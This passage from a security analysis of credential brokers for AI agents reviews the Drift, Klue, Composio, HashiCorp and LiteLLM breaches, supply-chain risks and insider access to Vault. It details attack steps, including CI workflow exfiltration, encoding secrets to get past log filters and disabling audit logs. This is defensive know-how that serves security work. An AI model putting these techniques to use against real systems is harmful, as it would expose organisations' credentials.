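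The attack on Drift in August 2025 reached many more companies. Drift is an AI chat agent that the sales-software company Salesloft provides for customers' websites and connects to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and used it to download code and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

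Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. One of Salesloft's sample queries reads the descriptions and comments in support cases, where people sometimes paste such secrets. Customers therefore had to replace credentials they had never given to Drift.

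Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The real number is probably between the two, since the first figure may include organizations that lost nothing and the second omits any affected organizations that did not disclose it.

Cutting off access took several rounds:

- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesloft said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe.
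- On 27 August, Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift, and the next day it disabled every Salesloft integration, as Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.
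- On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline. It came back on 16 September.

Salesloft's early assurance was wrong because the company based it on where it had seen misuse, but the attacker was also able to take tokens for other services. After a break-in at a token store, it is safer to revoke every token before investigating.

Salesloft could cancel all its OAuth tokens together by replacing the keys that identified Drift to the other services. But customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves at the services that issued them.

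In June 2026, an attacker compromised Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking competitors, in a similar way. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says the attacker used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' accounts. The code collected access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token.

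Klue learned of the attack when Salesforce alerted it on 12 June. Klue shut down the affected part of its service and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) reports that the attacker had begun querying customers' data before Klue warned the customers on 13 June. Salesforce disabled the app's connection on 17 June, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

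Klue responded much faster than Salesloft had, but the attackers still took a lot of its customers' data. Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026) reports that dozens of organizations were affected. Klue had about 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says the attackers used scripts to export the data in bulk and were extorting the victims.

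### Smithery's hosting flaw

Smithery hosts MCP servers for developers. In June 2025, GitGuardian found that Smithery's build system let a developer's settings point to files outside the developer's own code. One of those files held a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the servers.

The token seems to have been there to let the build system use Fly.io's store of packaged software. But it also let anyone who had it run code on any of Smithery's machines at Fly.io. The account contained more than 3,000 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded traffic at one server and saw a client's API key in a request.

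GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The summary of its article says the flaw "compromised" thousands of servers, but the article itself describes only what an attacker could have done.

In the traffic that GitGuardian recorded, the client sent its key with the request, so an attacker could have collected keys without finding a central store. An agent platform can therefore concentrate risk when customers' keys pass through its machines, even if it never saves them.

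### The breach at Composio

Composio keeps users' connections to services such as GitHub and Gmail, and makes calls for agents that other companies have built. Composio (2026) describes how an attacker got in on 21 May 2026:

1. The attacker tried many exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, until one gave them a foothold in an internal AI tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its systems and report failed connections.
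2. Through the tool, the attacker reached the automated systems that repair connections, which had wider access.
3. The attacker then registered malicious tools in the isolated environment where Composio runs its tools, and eventually ran their own code there.

The loss model treats an agent hijacking and a break-in at the broker as separate events. But at Composio, attackers got into the broker through an AI tool that the broker's own staff had connected to privileged systems. A company that counts only its customers' or employees' agents will miss such a tool.

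Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 41 others, some of them its own test accounts. It says these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of around 1.7 million. It also says it does not know the full impact of the attack.

The attacker also probably had access to a cache of 5,241 Composio API keys, which customers' programs use to call the broker. A thief with a customer's key could send requests as that customer's agents. In some cases the thief could perhaps have collected the users' tokens too, because Composio let customers switch off a setting that hid tokens in its replies. Composio now hides them regardless of the setting.

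Composio quickly revoked every user's GitHub token, revoked what it could at about 100 other services, and asked more than 50 companies to look for exposed credentials. On 23 May it began deleting all customer API keys created before 11 p.m. the previous day, which stopped the agents of any customer who had not switched to a new key.

Composio says it can't revoke some connections itself, under 5% of the total, because the services that issued the credentials don't allow it. If the total is 1.7 million, that could be up to 85,000 connections. At the loss model's 15 minutes each, canceling that many by hand would take about 21,000 hours, spread over thousands of people who might never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent, which makes an agent product, told customers in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach had affected some of their GitHub tokens, although Hyperagent's own systems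 were untouched. Mintlify, which had used Composio for its Slack agent, disabled the affected features.

### Would better tokens have helped?

Suppose each of the first four services in the table had left its customers' refresh tokens with a separate broker and received only narrowly scoped tokens that lasted an hour. Suppose also that Composio, which is itself a broker, had used such tokens internally.

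| Case | Narrow scopes | One-hour tokens | Sender-constrained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | A token for creating documents would probably not have led to Vercel; one for reading email might have | A copied token would have stopped working within an hour | A copy would have failed outside Context.ai's cloud |
| Drift | Without access to support cases, the attacker would have found fewer secrets | Exports would have stopped within an hour of the attacker losing access to Drift's cloud | Would have blocked exports from the attacker's own machines |
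| Klue | The attacker could have copied only the records Klue needed | Little help while the malicious code was running | Little help if the malicious code could get requests signed |
| Smithery | The Fly.io token could not have run code on customers' servers | Little help, since the attacker could have repeated the theft | A copied Fly.io token would have failed; customers' API keys would still have worked |
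| Composio | Less damage from each stolen token | Little help during the attack; less to cancel afterward | Little help during the attack; copies useless afterward |

Narrow scopes would have helped in every case, but only by removing permissions the product could work without. A sales assistant has to read customer records, so an attacker who takes it over can usually read them too.

The benefit of one-hour tokens depends on how long the attacker keeps access to the service that holds them. Larsen and colleagues report that the Salesforce exports took place over about 10 days. If the attacker had copied the tokens once and left, one-hour tokens would have limited the exports to one hour, still enough time for a script to export many records. But Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated, dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. If the attacker could still reach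 Drift's cloud in August, they could have collected new tokens every hour, and short lifetimes would have changed little.

Sender-constrained tokens have the same limit, and they also need support from the services that accept them. Customers might have gotten much of the same protection more easily by accepting Drift's tokens only from the published list of internet addresses that all its genuine requests came from. Many of the attacker's requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and would have failed. The attacker would have had to send them through Drift's own servers, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

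### The argument over token hoarding

Companies that sell brokers attribute the Context.ai case to an app storing long-lived, broad tokens that it should not have held. Arcade calls this "token hoarding" and argues that AI makes an old problem worse because developers don't know in advance which tools an agent will need, so they ask for every permission it might use. Maida, who works for the broker company Keycard, adds that developers also want long-lived tokens because their products need persistent access.

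This description fits the incidents at Context.ai, Drift and Klue well. In all three, the attackers used valid tokens, and none of the companies involved has reported a flaw in Google or Salesforce.

The vendors, however, propose to solve this by storing the tokens themselves. Maida proposes a minting design, in which Keycard would issue the agent a token for one task at a time, but Keycard states in its documentation that it stores access and refresh tokens from outside providers. Arcade keeps users' tokens in an encrypted vault with a separate entry for each user, and acknowledges that a token store is "a high-value target". Auth0, a login company, stores GitHub tokens in a product called Token Vault.

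Somebody has to keep these tokens if agents are to work while their users are away. The vendors are in effect arguing that a specialist should keep them instead of the agent's developer.

That argument is still reasonable. If Context.ai had used a broker like Keycard, an intruder in its cloud would have had to request each Google token and satisfy the policy. Maida suggests that the broker could spot such requests because they would come from unfamiliar machines. It could not spot them this way if the intruder sent them from Context.ai's own cloud, but then the intruder's access would have ended when Context.ai shut that cloud down in March. In the actual incident, the shutdown did not cancel tokens that the intruder had already copied.

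Context.ai may already have used something similar, though. It says its agents acted in users' accounts through "another 3rd-party service", but doesn't name the service or say where the stolen tokens were stored. Arcade writes that Context.ai's agent software and token vault were the same system, which Context.ai's statement neither confirms nor rules out. The case therefore can't show that a broker would have kept the tokens safe.

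The breach at Composio is better evidence on that question, and it is less favorable to the vendors, because the attacker got about 5,000 tokens that a specialist held. *The OAuth Token Security Question Every Team Should Be Asking*, from Scalekit, another broker vendor, points out that encryption does not protect tokens in use. Keycard, for example, keeps each decryption key in memory for up to 15 minutes or 10,000 uses. The limit reduces what an intruder could decrypt with one copied key, but an intruder who controlled the service could presumably request the key again.

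Arcade concedes that its design "does not make the control plane invincible". It recommends that customers run the broker in their own cloud, so that a break-in at one broker affects only that customer. Separate brokers make a mass loss much less likely, as with the ten brokers in the loss model, but they lower the average loss only if customers protect them better than the vendor would.

According to Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us*, a customer can now keep the encryption keys and run the proxy that uses the credentials, while Composio runs the rest. An attacker who stole Composio's database would then get only encrypted tokens from that customer. Composio adds that when the customer revokes the master key, "every credential goes dead immediately". That is true of the encrypted copies, but a decrypted token that an attacker has already copied keeps working until it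 expires or the service that issued it cancels it.

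## Supply-chain attacks on the broker's own software

A supply-chain attack reaches the victim through a supplier. A customer that runs its own proxy and keeps its own encryption keys still depends on whoever writes the broker's software. If an attacker changes that software, the altered version runs with all the broker's permissions and can copy the master secrets as it decrypts them.

### Who can change a broker's code

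Code passes through several systems on its way to a customer, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to change it:

- The source repository, where developers keep the code. An attacker with a developer's account can add code there, though other developers may review it first.
- The build system, which turns the code into a finished program. Much of this work is continuous integration (CI), in which each change to the code starts automatic jobs that build and test it. The jobs often have access to the credentials for publishing a release.
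- Dependencies, which are other people's programs that the broker includes or that the build system runs.
- The signing key, which the supplier uses to mark a release as genuine.
- The package registry, a public site that distributes releases. PyPI is the main one for the Python programming language.
- The update channel, through which each customer's machines fetch new versions, often automatically.

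A broker's access rules don't cover its software supply chain. The example company can decide which of its engineers may read the 200 secrets, but not who maintains the broker's dependencies, and a malicious version of one dependency could read the same secrets.

One bad release can also reach brokers that are otherwise separate. Suppose the company's ten brokers run in different cloud accounts under different administrators, but each installs the newest version every night. A malicious release could take over all ten by morning, and a common cause like this limits the benefit of splitting a store. The same release could reach the supplier's other customers that night.

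### The intrusion at HashiCorp

On 5 December 2026, attackers got into the systems that build HashiCorp's software, including Vault.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), a bulletin from 7 December, reports that the company found potentially malicious activity in its CI systems and took steps to contain it. HashiCorp was still assessing whether the attackers had reached the credentials it uses to build, sign and distribute software. It had found no evidence that they had tampered with a published release, but it restricted new releases as a precaution. The bulletin names no accounts or repositories and does not confirm that anyone stole a signing key.

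The details come from outside researchers. The security company Aikido was the first to report them. According to Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, two of HashiCorp's bot accounts, which programs use for routine work, added malicious code to 12 repositories. Aikido found that credentials had left the build systems of at least six:

- Vault
- Packer, which builds machine images
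- HashiCorp's website for developers
- the add-ons that connect Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud systems, to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds

The credentials appear to include HashiCorp's release keys, a login for its signing service, and tokens for publishing software. They belong to HashiCorp, not to the customers who keep their secrets in Vault.

Singh (2026), in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*, used GitHub's public logs to reconstruct the attack, which lasted about six hours. In Vault's repository it worked like this:

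1. A bot created a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main code. The branch contained a workflow, a file that tells GitHub which commands to run. The attackers named it "docs-check", as if it checked the documentation.
2. The bot had permission to write to the repository, so GitHub ran the workflow as soon as the branch appeared and gave it the secrets it asked for.
3. The workflow sent eight secrets to the attackers' server, including Amazon keys and a GitHub token labeled "elevated". The server replied "ok".
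4. The bot deleted the branch within minutes.

The attackers never merged this code into the main branch, so HashiCorp's developers had no chance to reject it in the review that normally precedes a merge. A supplier can reduce this risk by giving release credentials only to jobs that run from the main branch.

The attackers also changed their methods during the day. When direct connections to their server timed out, they sent the secrets through a tunnel. Later they saved secrets in files that GitHub attaches to a job, or printed them in the job's public log. Blocking outbound connections doesn't stop these last two methods, because GitHub itself stores the files and logs. GitHub has a filter that tries to hide secrets in logs, but the attackers encoded the secrets before printing them, and ThreatRoundup's *HashiCorp’s Own Bots Were Turned on Its Release Signing Keys* (2026) explains that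 the filter doesn't catch encoded secrets.

Singh's count differs from Aikido's, partly because a reply from the attackers' server is stronger proof of theft than a file the attackers could have downloaded. The logs show the server receiving secrets from four repositories, two of which are not on Aikido's list of six. Singh also found release and signing credentials in downloadable files from a fifth. Together, the two lists name eight repositories.

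### What the attackers failed to get

Parts of the attack failed. *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems* (Otto, 2026) reports, citing Aikido's research, that the attackers' code used temporary identity tokens from GitHub to try to reach HashiCorp's internal secrets server. The server refused connections from the machines GitHub provides for running jobs. Amazon's token service refused requests for the company's cloud roles, and GitHub held some of the jobs because they looked suspicious. ThreatRoundup's summary of the same research is slightly more cautious about Amazon, saying that it refused "some" of the role requests.

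These failures support the case for central credential services. The attackers got secrets that HashiCorp had stored alongside its code, where any job in the repository could request them, but they did not, at least by this route, get secrets held behind a service that checked where a request came from.

By 8 December, neither HashiCorp nor Aikido had found a tampered release, but the investigation was only three days old and nobody had explained how the attackers took over the bots. Oliver Smith, a researcher at Aikido, told Otto that the activity looked like "the middle slice of a larger intrusion" and had probably continued outside GitHub with the stolen credentials. HashiCorp also listed three suspicious internet addresses that Aikido had not reported, and hasn't said what the attackers used them for.

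### The signing key that HashiCorp replaced in 2021

HashiCorp had to replace a signing key in 2021 after an attack on Codecov, whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' build systems downloaded and ran a script from Codecov. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), attackers found a storage key in a software image Codecov had published and used it to change the script. The changed version copied the environment variables of every build that ran it.

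HashiCorp's variables included the private key it used to sign the checksums of its downloads. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and customers recompute it to check that nobody has altered the file. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) dates the attackers' access to Codecov from 31 January to 1 April 2021. HashiCorp revoked the key on 22 April, a week after Codecov made the attack public, so a thief could have had a working key for up to 81 days. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone else had used it.

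Terraform automatically checks the signatures on add-ons it downloads, so to replace the key, HashiCorp had to re-sign most of its existing releases and publish new versions of Terraform that recognized the new key. Customers who kept an old version presumably went on trusting the old key.

After the CircleCI breach, HashiCorp replaced signing keys again as a precaution. It planned to replace the key for Linux packages on 23 January 2023 and revoke the old one on 24 April (*HCSEC-2023-01*, 2023). The three-month gap gives customers time to switch, but a thief could also use the old key until it is revoked.

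The 2026 theft looks more dangerous than the 2021 one. The Codecov attackers collected whatever variables they found at many companies and may not have known what HashiCorp's key was for. The key also didn't cover HashiCorp's separate signatures for Mac, Windows and Linux packages. In 2026 the attackers asked for secrets by name, and ThreatRoundup reports that the stolen credentials together would let someone build, sign and publish a release.

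### A security scanner and an AI gateway

In March 2026, attackers did publish malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM. A group called TeamPCP reached it through Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua Security:

1. Around the end of February, the attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow to steal an access token from Trivy's GitHub project, according to Akamai (2026).
2. On 1 March, Trivy's developers announced the theft and replaced their credentials. They missed some, and Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that the attackers kept some access.
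3. On 19 March, TeamPCP used the project's bot account to release a malicious version of Trivy, as described in Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. It stole credentials from each build system that ran it and then performed the normal scan, so nothing looked wrong.
4. LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that it neither asked for a particular version nor compared a checksum. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the exposure of a publishing token to this malicious scanner.
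5. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing its release process.

Dholakia and Jaffer report that the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages containers. It sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Three days later the campaign reached a second Python package, telnyx, according to Datadog Security Labs.

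LiteLLM had run the scanner to make its software safer. A company that gives a security tool access to its broker's build system should count the tool's developers among the people who could change the broker.

### How many systems did it reach?

G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) suggests that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the malicious versions in the March attack. This claim is widely repeated but much too confident. In their statement for LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaffer give no total. They say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and that customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were not affected.

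The best available figure from PyPI's download records is 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, counted by Daniel Hnyk and reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). Even if each download had gone to a different system, the total would be less than a quarter of 200,000.

The number of downloads is also a poor estimate of the number of victims. A build system may download the same package dozens of times a day, and some downloads probably came from mirrors and researchers. But a company could have downloaded the package once, built it into a software image, and run that image on hundreds of machines. The number of victims could be well below 47,000 or somewhat above it, and nobody has published a reliable count.

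Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. A company could have installed the malware through one of these packages without choosing to use LiteLLM.

### LiteLLM's second bad release

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week after the March attack and rebuilt its release process. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the changes, which included separate repositories for testing and releasing, signed Docker images, and publishing to PyPI without long-lived credentials. In October an attacker got another malicious version published anyway. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

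1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and decided to cancel the key, but never did.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. LiteLLM had stored it there so that agents could propose changes to code. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and worked for every repository.
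3. With that token, the attacker ran workflows that stole the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release process at a malicious repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

The malicious repository belonged to "Berri-AI", not "BerriAI", which owns the real one, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI blocked the release after about an hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for more than two and a half hours, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

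The Agent Platform was in effect a small credential broker, and it held a far more powerful token than its agents needed. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would not have given the attacker control of the release process. The malware, which ran whenever Python started, then targeted other credential stores. According to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*, it took the provider keys that customers had saved in LiteLLM. An attack that began with one company's agent credentials could therefore give the attacker many other companies' credentials.

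### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key approved a file, and that the file hasn't changed since. Customers normally take the signature as proof that the supplier approved the file, because only the supplier should have the key. If a thief has the key too, a forged release will pass the same check as a genuine one. Aikido's researchers therefore warn that a valid HashiCorp signature won't be enough until the company confirms that it has replaced the credentials.

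The date on a signature doesn't help much either. Unless an independent service recorded the time, a thief can set a computer's clock back and make a new signature appear older than the theft.

A separate signing service has the same limit as a hardware-held key, because an attacker who can log in to it can get files signed without copying the key. HashiCorp can cancel the login, but any malicious file already signed would stay valid until HashiCorp revoked the key or told customers to reject that file.

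LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October, so the attacker didn't need to steal a signing key. In November, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it signs and there is no stored key to steal. This is an improvement, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the real pipeline would still have signed the malicious version.

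### Pinning a version

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install, so that a new release has no effect until someone changes the setting. Pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image from the March attack, which would probably have failed at an earlier step if LiteLLM had also pinned Trivy.

Pinning a version number does not always protect a customer. TeamPCP also took over Trivy's add-on for GitHub workflows and moved nearly all its version labels to malicious code, so anyone who had pinned one of those labels got the malicious code. Pinning a checksum prevents this, because an attacker can't in practice produce a different file with the same checksum. For the same reason, checksums that a customer saved before 5 December still protect the HashiCorp versions it already uses, even if the attackers have the signing key.

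The Codecov attack ended because a customer calculated a checksum for the script and noticed that it didn't match the one on GitHub. The attackers had changed the script but not the checksum on GitHub, which was stored separately. If Codecov had kept both in the same place, the attackers could have changed both.

Pinning doesn't help a customer judge whether a new version is safe. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that checksums would not have caught the March attack on LiteLLM, since the malicious version was a legitimate upload to PyPI. A customer who upgraded that morning would have saved the malicious file's checksum, and the file would then have passed verification.

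### Waiting before an upgrade

Both malicious LiteLLM releases were removed within three hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. Waiting works because other people install the release first, or researchers examine it. In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 26 minutes after the release reached PyPI. But a day's wait would not have stopped the altered Codecov script, which went unnoticed for two months.

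The delay also applies to security fixes. In March, Dholakia and Jaffer advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until they had verified a newer one. The advice was sensible at the time, but 1.82.6 contained the SQL injection flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in April. A customer who followed the advice and then forgot about the pin would have avoided the malware but remained exposed to SQL injection by anyone who could reach the gateway.

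How long to wait before updating therefore depends on how fast attackers exploit a newly announced flaw. Sysdig recorded the first attack on that flaw 36 hours after it appeared in GitHub's global database. A company that waited one day after the listing could have installed the fix in time, while one that waited seven days would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

Users may have less time to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. LiteLLM (2026) argues that, with AI agents, a public fix can immediately show attackers how to exploit the flaw, and it now sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. This helps customers who have access, but the registry is another update channel that an attacker could take over. Even an attacker with only read access would learn about flaws that most users had not yet fixed.

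HashiCorp's customers face a harder version of the same tradeoff. The company has advised them to avoid automatic upgrades while it replaces its credentials, which is reasonable as long as no one finds a serious flaw in Vault in the meantime. In 2025, Cyata found several that had been there for years. If another emerges this month, customers will have to choose between a version with a known flaw and a new one whose signature they can't fully trust. They would need another way to verify the fix, such as a checksum from a channel the attackers could not have reached.

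The example company can limit the damage from a malicious release by updating its ten brokers in stages. If it updates one and waits a day before updating the rest, a malicious release that someone discovers within that day exposes 20 secrets instead of 200. Urgent fixes can move faster, but a person should decide that, because an attacker can also label a malicious release an urgent security fix.

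### Rebuilding the software and approving releases

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then rebuild a release and compare the result with the published file, without trusting the supplier's build system or signing key.

Rebuilding the program from its public code and comparing the result with the release would probably have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. In March the attackers uploaded packages that didn't match the public code, and in October the release came from a different repository. After the March attack, LiteLLM did a similar check on its earlier releases, comparing the contents of each with the corresponding version of the code. The comparison protects customers only if someone makes it before the release is installed. It also misses malicious code in the real repository or in a dependency, because the rebuilt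 program will contain the same code.

Separate approval works at an earlier step, by requiring someone outside the build system to agree before a release goes out. LiteLLM had a strong version of this rule, in which an engineer had to start each release and a special account that worked only on one physical device in the office had to approve it. But the week of the attack, the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster. Any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

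Wang acknowledges that the original rule might not have stopped the attack, since the attacker also had the organization owner's token and could have switched the rule off. The attacker used that token to disable the release repository's restrictions when they blocked a change.

An attacker who controls an account that can change an approval rule can therefore get around the rule. A supplier is safer if the signing service enforces the rule, under administrators who don't control the code repository, and if approvals require hardware that an attacker can't copy. A company choosing a broker could ask the supplier whether any single account can publish a release alone, including by changing the rules first.

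## Insiders with access to the broker

Some people's jobs give them access to a broker's master secrets, so they can take them without exploiting a flaw or tampering with a release. At CircleCI and LastPass, outsiders first had to take over an employee's computer, a step that a dishonest employee can skip.

Hartman lists eleven threats, but a dishonest broker administrator isn't among them, and he doesn't specify who may change the policy in his design. EdgeX Foundry's *Threat Model*, written for an open-source platform that runs on connected devices, acknowledges that a privileged administrator can bypass all access controls, but assumes that nobody has that position without authorization.

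### Who can reach the secrets

The table is for a company that keeps its broker's secrets in HashiCorp Vault and runs both the broker and Vault in a rented cloud account. In a small company, one person may have several of these roles.

| Role | What the person could do | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Broker administrator | Read secrets, change the rules, switch off logging | The broker's audit log, while logging is on |
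| Policy author | Give an account access to every secret | The audit log, as a policy change and then a series of reads |
| Encryption-key administrator | Decrypt a copy of the store, or delete the key and lock everyone out | The key service's log |
| Cloud account owner | Copy disks, get into the broker's machine, read its memory | The cloud provider's log for copied disks and changed permissions; perhaps nowhere for memory |
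| Backup staff | Copy the encrypted store or restore an old version | The backup system's log |
| Support staff | Reset an administrator's login, or find secrets in crash reports | The login system's log for resets; perhaps nowhere for crash reports |
| Hosting provider's employees | Potentially any of the above | The provider's internal logs, which customers may not be able to see |

Policy authors are easy to overlook because they may have no permission to read secrets. HashiCorp publishes instructions for creating a policy that allows every operation on every path in Vault, and following them requires only permission to write policies. The new policy has no effect until it applies to someone, but an author who can edit a policy that already covers their own account can add permissions to it.

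HashiCorp also states that Vault isn't designed to protect against someone who can inspect its memory, run code on its machine or control its storage. The owner of the cloud account Vault runs in can usually do all three. Vault's log doesn't record someone reading the memory, because no request reaches Vault. Someone who controls the storage but has no keys can still replace the data with an old copy, which might restore the account of an administrator the company has since dismissed.

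### What the audit log can miss

Vault's audit log records each request and response before the caller receives a secret, and HashiCorp warns that Vault stops working if every log destination fails. By default, the log contains a keyed hash of each secret, which is a code computed from the secret and a separate key. An investigator who finds a leaked secret can compute its hash and search the log to find who received it.

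An administrator can get around this by switching the log off. Vault's documentation describes a request that disables a log destination and requires a special permission called sudo. Once the last destination is off, Vault keeps running but records nothing. HashiCorp notes that even after the destination is switched back on, Vault can no longer compute codes that match the old entries, so the investigator's search stops working.

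The company should therefore copy every log entry immediately to a system that the broker's administrators don't control. Hartman's write-once storage would protect the entries already there, and an alarm should go off if the broker suddenly stops sending new ones.

Someone also has to notice the right log entries. A detection rule from the monitoring company Datadog flags use of Vault's root policy, which permits everything, and requests to create new root tokens. HashiCorp's instructions suggest the name "admin" for an all-powerful policy, so a token with that policy would not match the rule. An alert on every policy change would catch it but cause more false alarms.

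### A key split among five people

Dual control means that no one person can carry out a sensitive operation alone. In Vault, it applies mainly to startup. HashiCorp explains that Vault encrypts its data with one key, encrypts that key with a root key, and encrypts the root key with an unseal key. By default, it splits the unseal key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it.

A parabola illustrates the method, Shamir's secret sharing. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola. With only two, every crossing height is still possible, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

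Suppose the example company gives the shares to five employees, and the server restarts on a Monday morning.

1. Vault starts up sealed. It has the encrypted data but can't read it.
2. Two employees enter their shares, and Vault stays sealed.
3. A third enters a share at 9:00. Vault reconstructs the unseal key, decrypts the other keys and begins answering requests.
4. At 9:05, an administrator logs in with an account that may read every path. A script copies all 200 master secrets in seconds.

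The split prevents one person from starting the store and prevents one or two share holders from decrypting a stolen disk. It does nothing about step 4, because after startup only Vault's ordinary access rules apply. Threshold signing is stricter, since several parties have to take part every time someone uses the key.

The split also makes restarts slower. If each of the five holders has an 80% chance of being reachable at night, at least three are reachable about 94% of the time, so roughly one nighttime restart in 17 has to wait. Sealing the store takes only one operator with root privileges, according to HashiCorp. That is useful during a break-in, but it also lets one dishonest operator stop every agent until three share holders respond.

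HashiCorp's documentation recommends automatic unsealing for most users, in which an outside key service, often the cloud provider's, decrypts the root key at startup. Under this setup, the five employees hold recovery keys, which can authorize operations such as creating a root token but, as HashiCorp warns, can't decrypt the root key. A single engineer can restart the store without their help. If someone permanently deletes the cloud key, all five employees together can't open the store.

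With automatic unsealing, someone who has a copy of the data and permission to use the cloud key can also decrypt the whole store elsewhere, without sending Vault a request. Any record of the decryption would be in the key service's log, not in Vault's. Vault sends the key service the same kind of request when it starts, so an extra one could look like a restart. The company can restore some protection by keeping the key in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

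### Emergency access

Hartman's design includes a two-person bypass of the normal rules for emergencies, which expires after 30 minutes by default and triggers a mandatory review. An insider could easily copy 200 secrets in that time, and the copies would keep working after the bypass expires. The review should therefore list every secret that anyone read during the emergency, and the company should replace them all.

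Hartman also doesn't say what the credential delivery point should accept during a bypass in place of the policy decision point's signed approval. The delivery point could require signatures from both people's hardware security keys.

Vault's emergency procedure creates a root token. HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* describes how one person starts the process, receives a one-time password and asks the key holders to approve. Once enough of them have entered their keys, that person uses the password to decode the token. One person therefore ends up with unlimited access, even though three people may have to agree. Another key holder should watch the session and make sure somebody revokes the token at the end.

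A policy author may not need this procedure, since the all-powerful policy gives nearly the same access without anyone else's approval. A company that wants dual control over secrets also has to require a second person for policy changes.

### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Court records describe what an administrator can do with legitimate access. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York maker of wireless equipment and administered its Amazon cloud accounts. The Justice Department does not name the company, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti.

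According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), Sharp downloaded gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020 while interviewing for a job elsewhere. TechTarget, citing the indictment, reports that he copied 155 code repositories. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible.

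In January 2021, while Sharp was on the team repairing the damage, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed backdoor. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

Sharp hid his internet address with a commercial VPN. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021) reports that his home connection failed briefly during the theft and exposed his real address. After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an outside hacker had taken over the company's Amazon accounts. The share price then fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6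 million in restitution.

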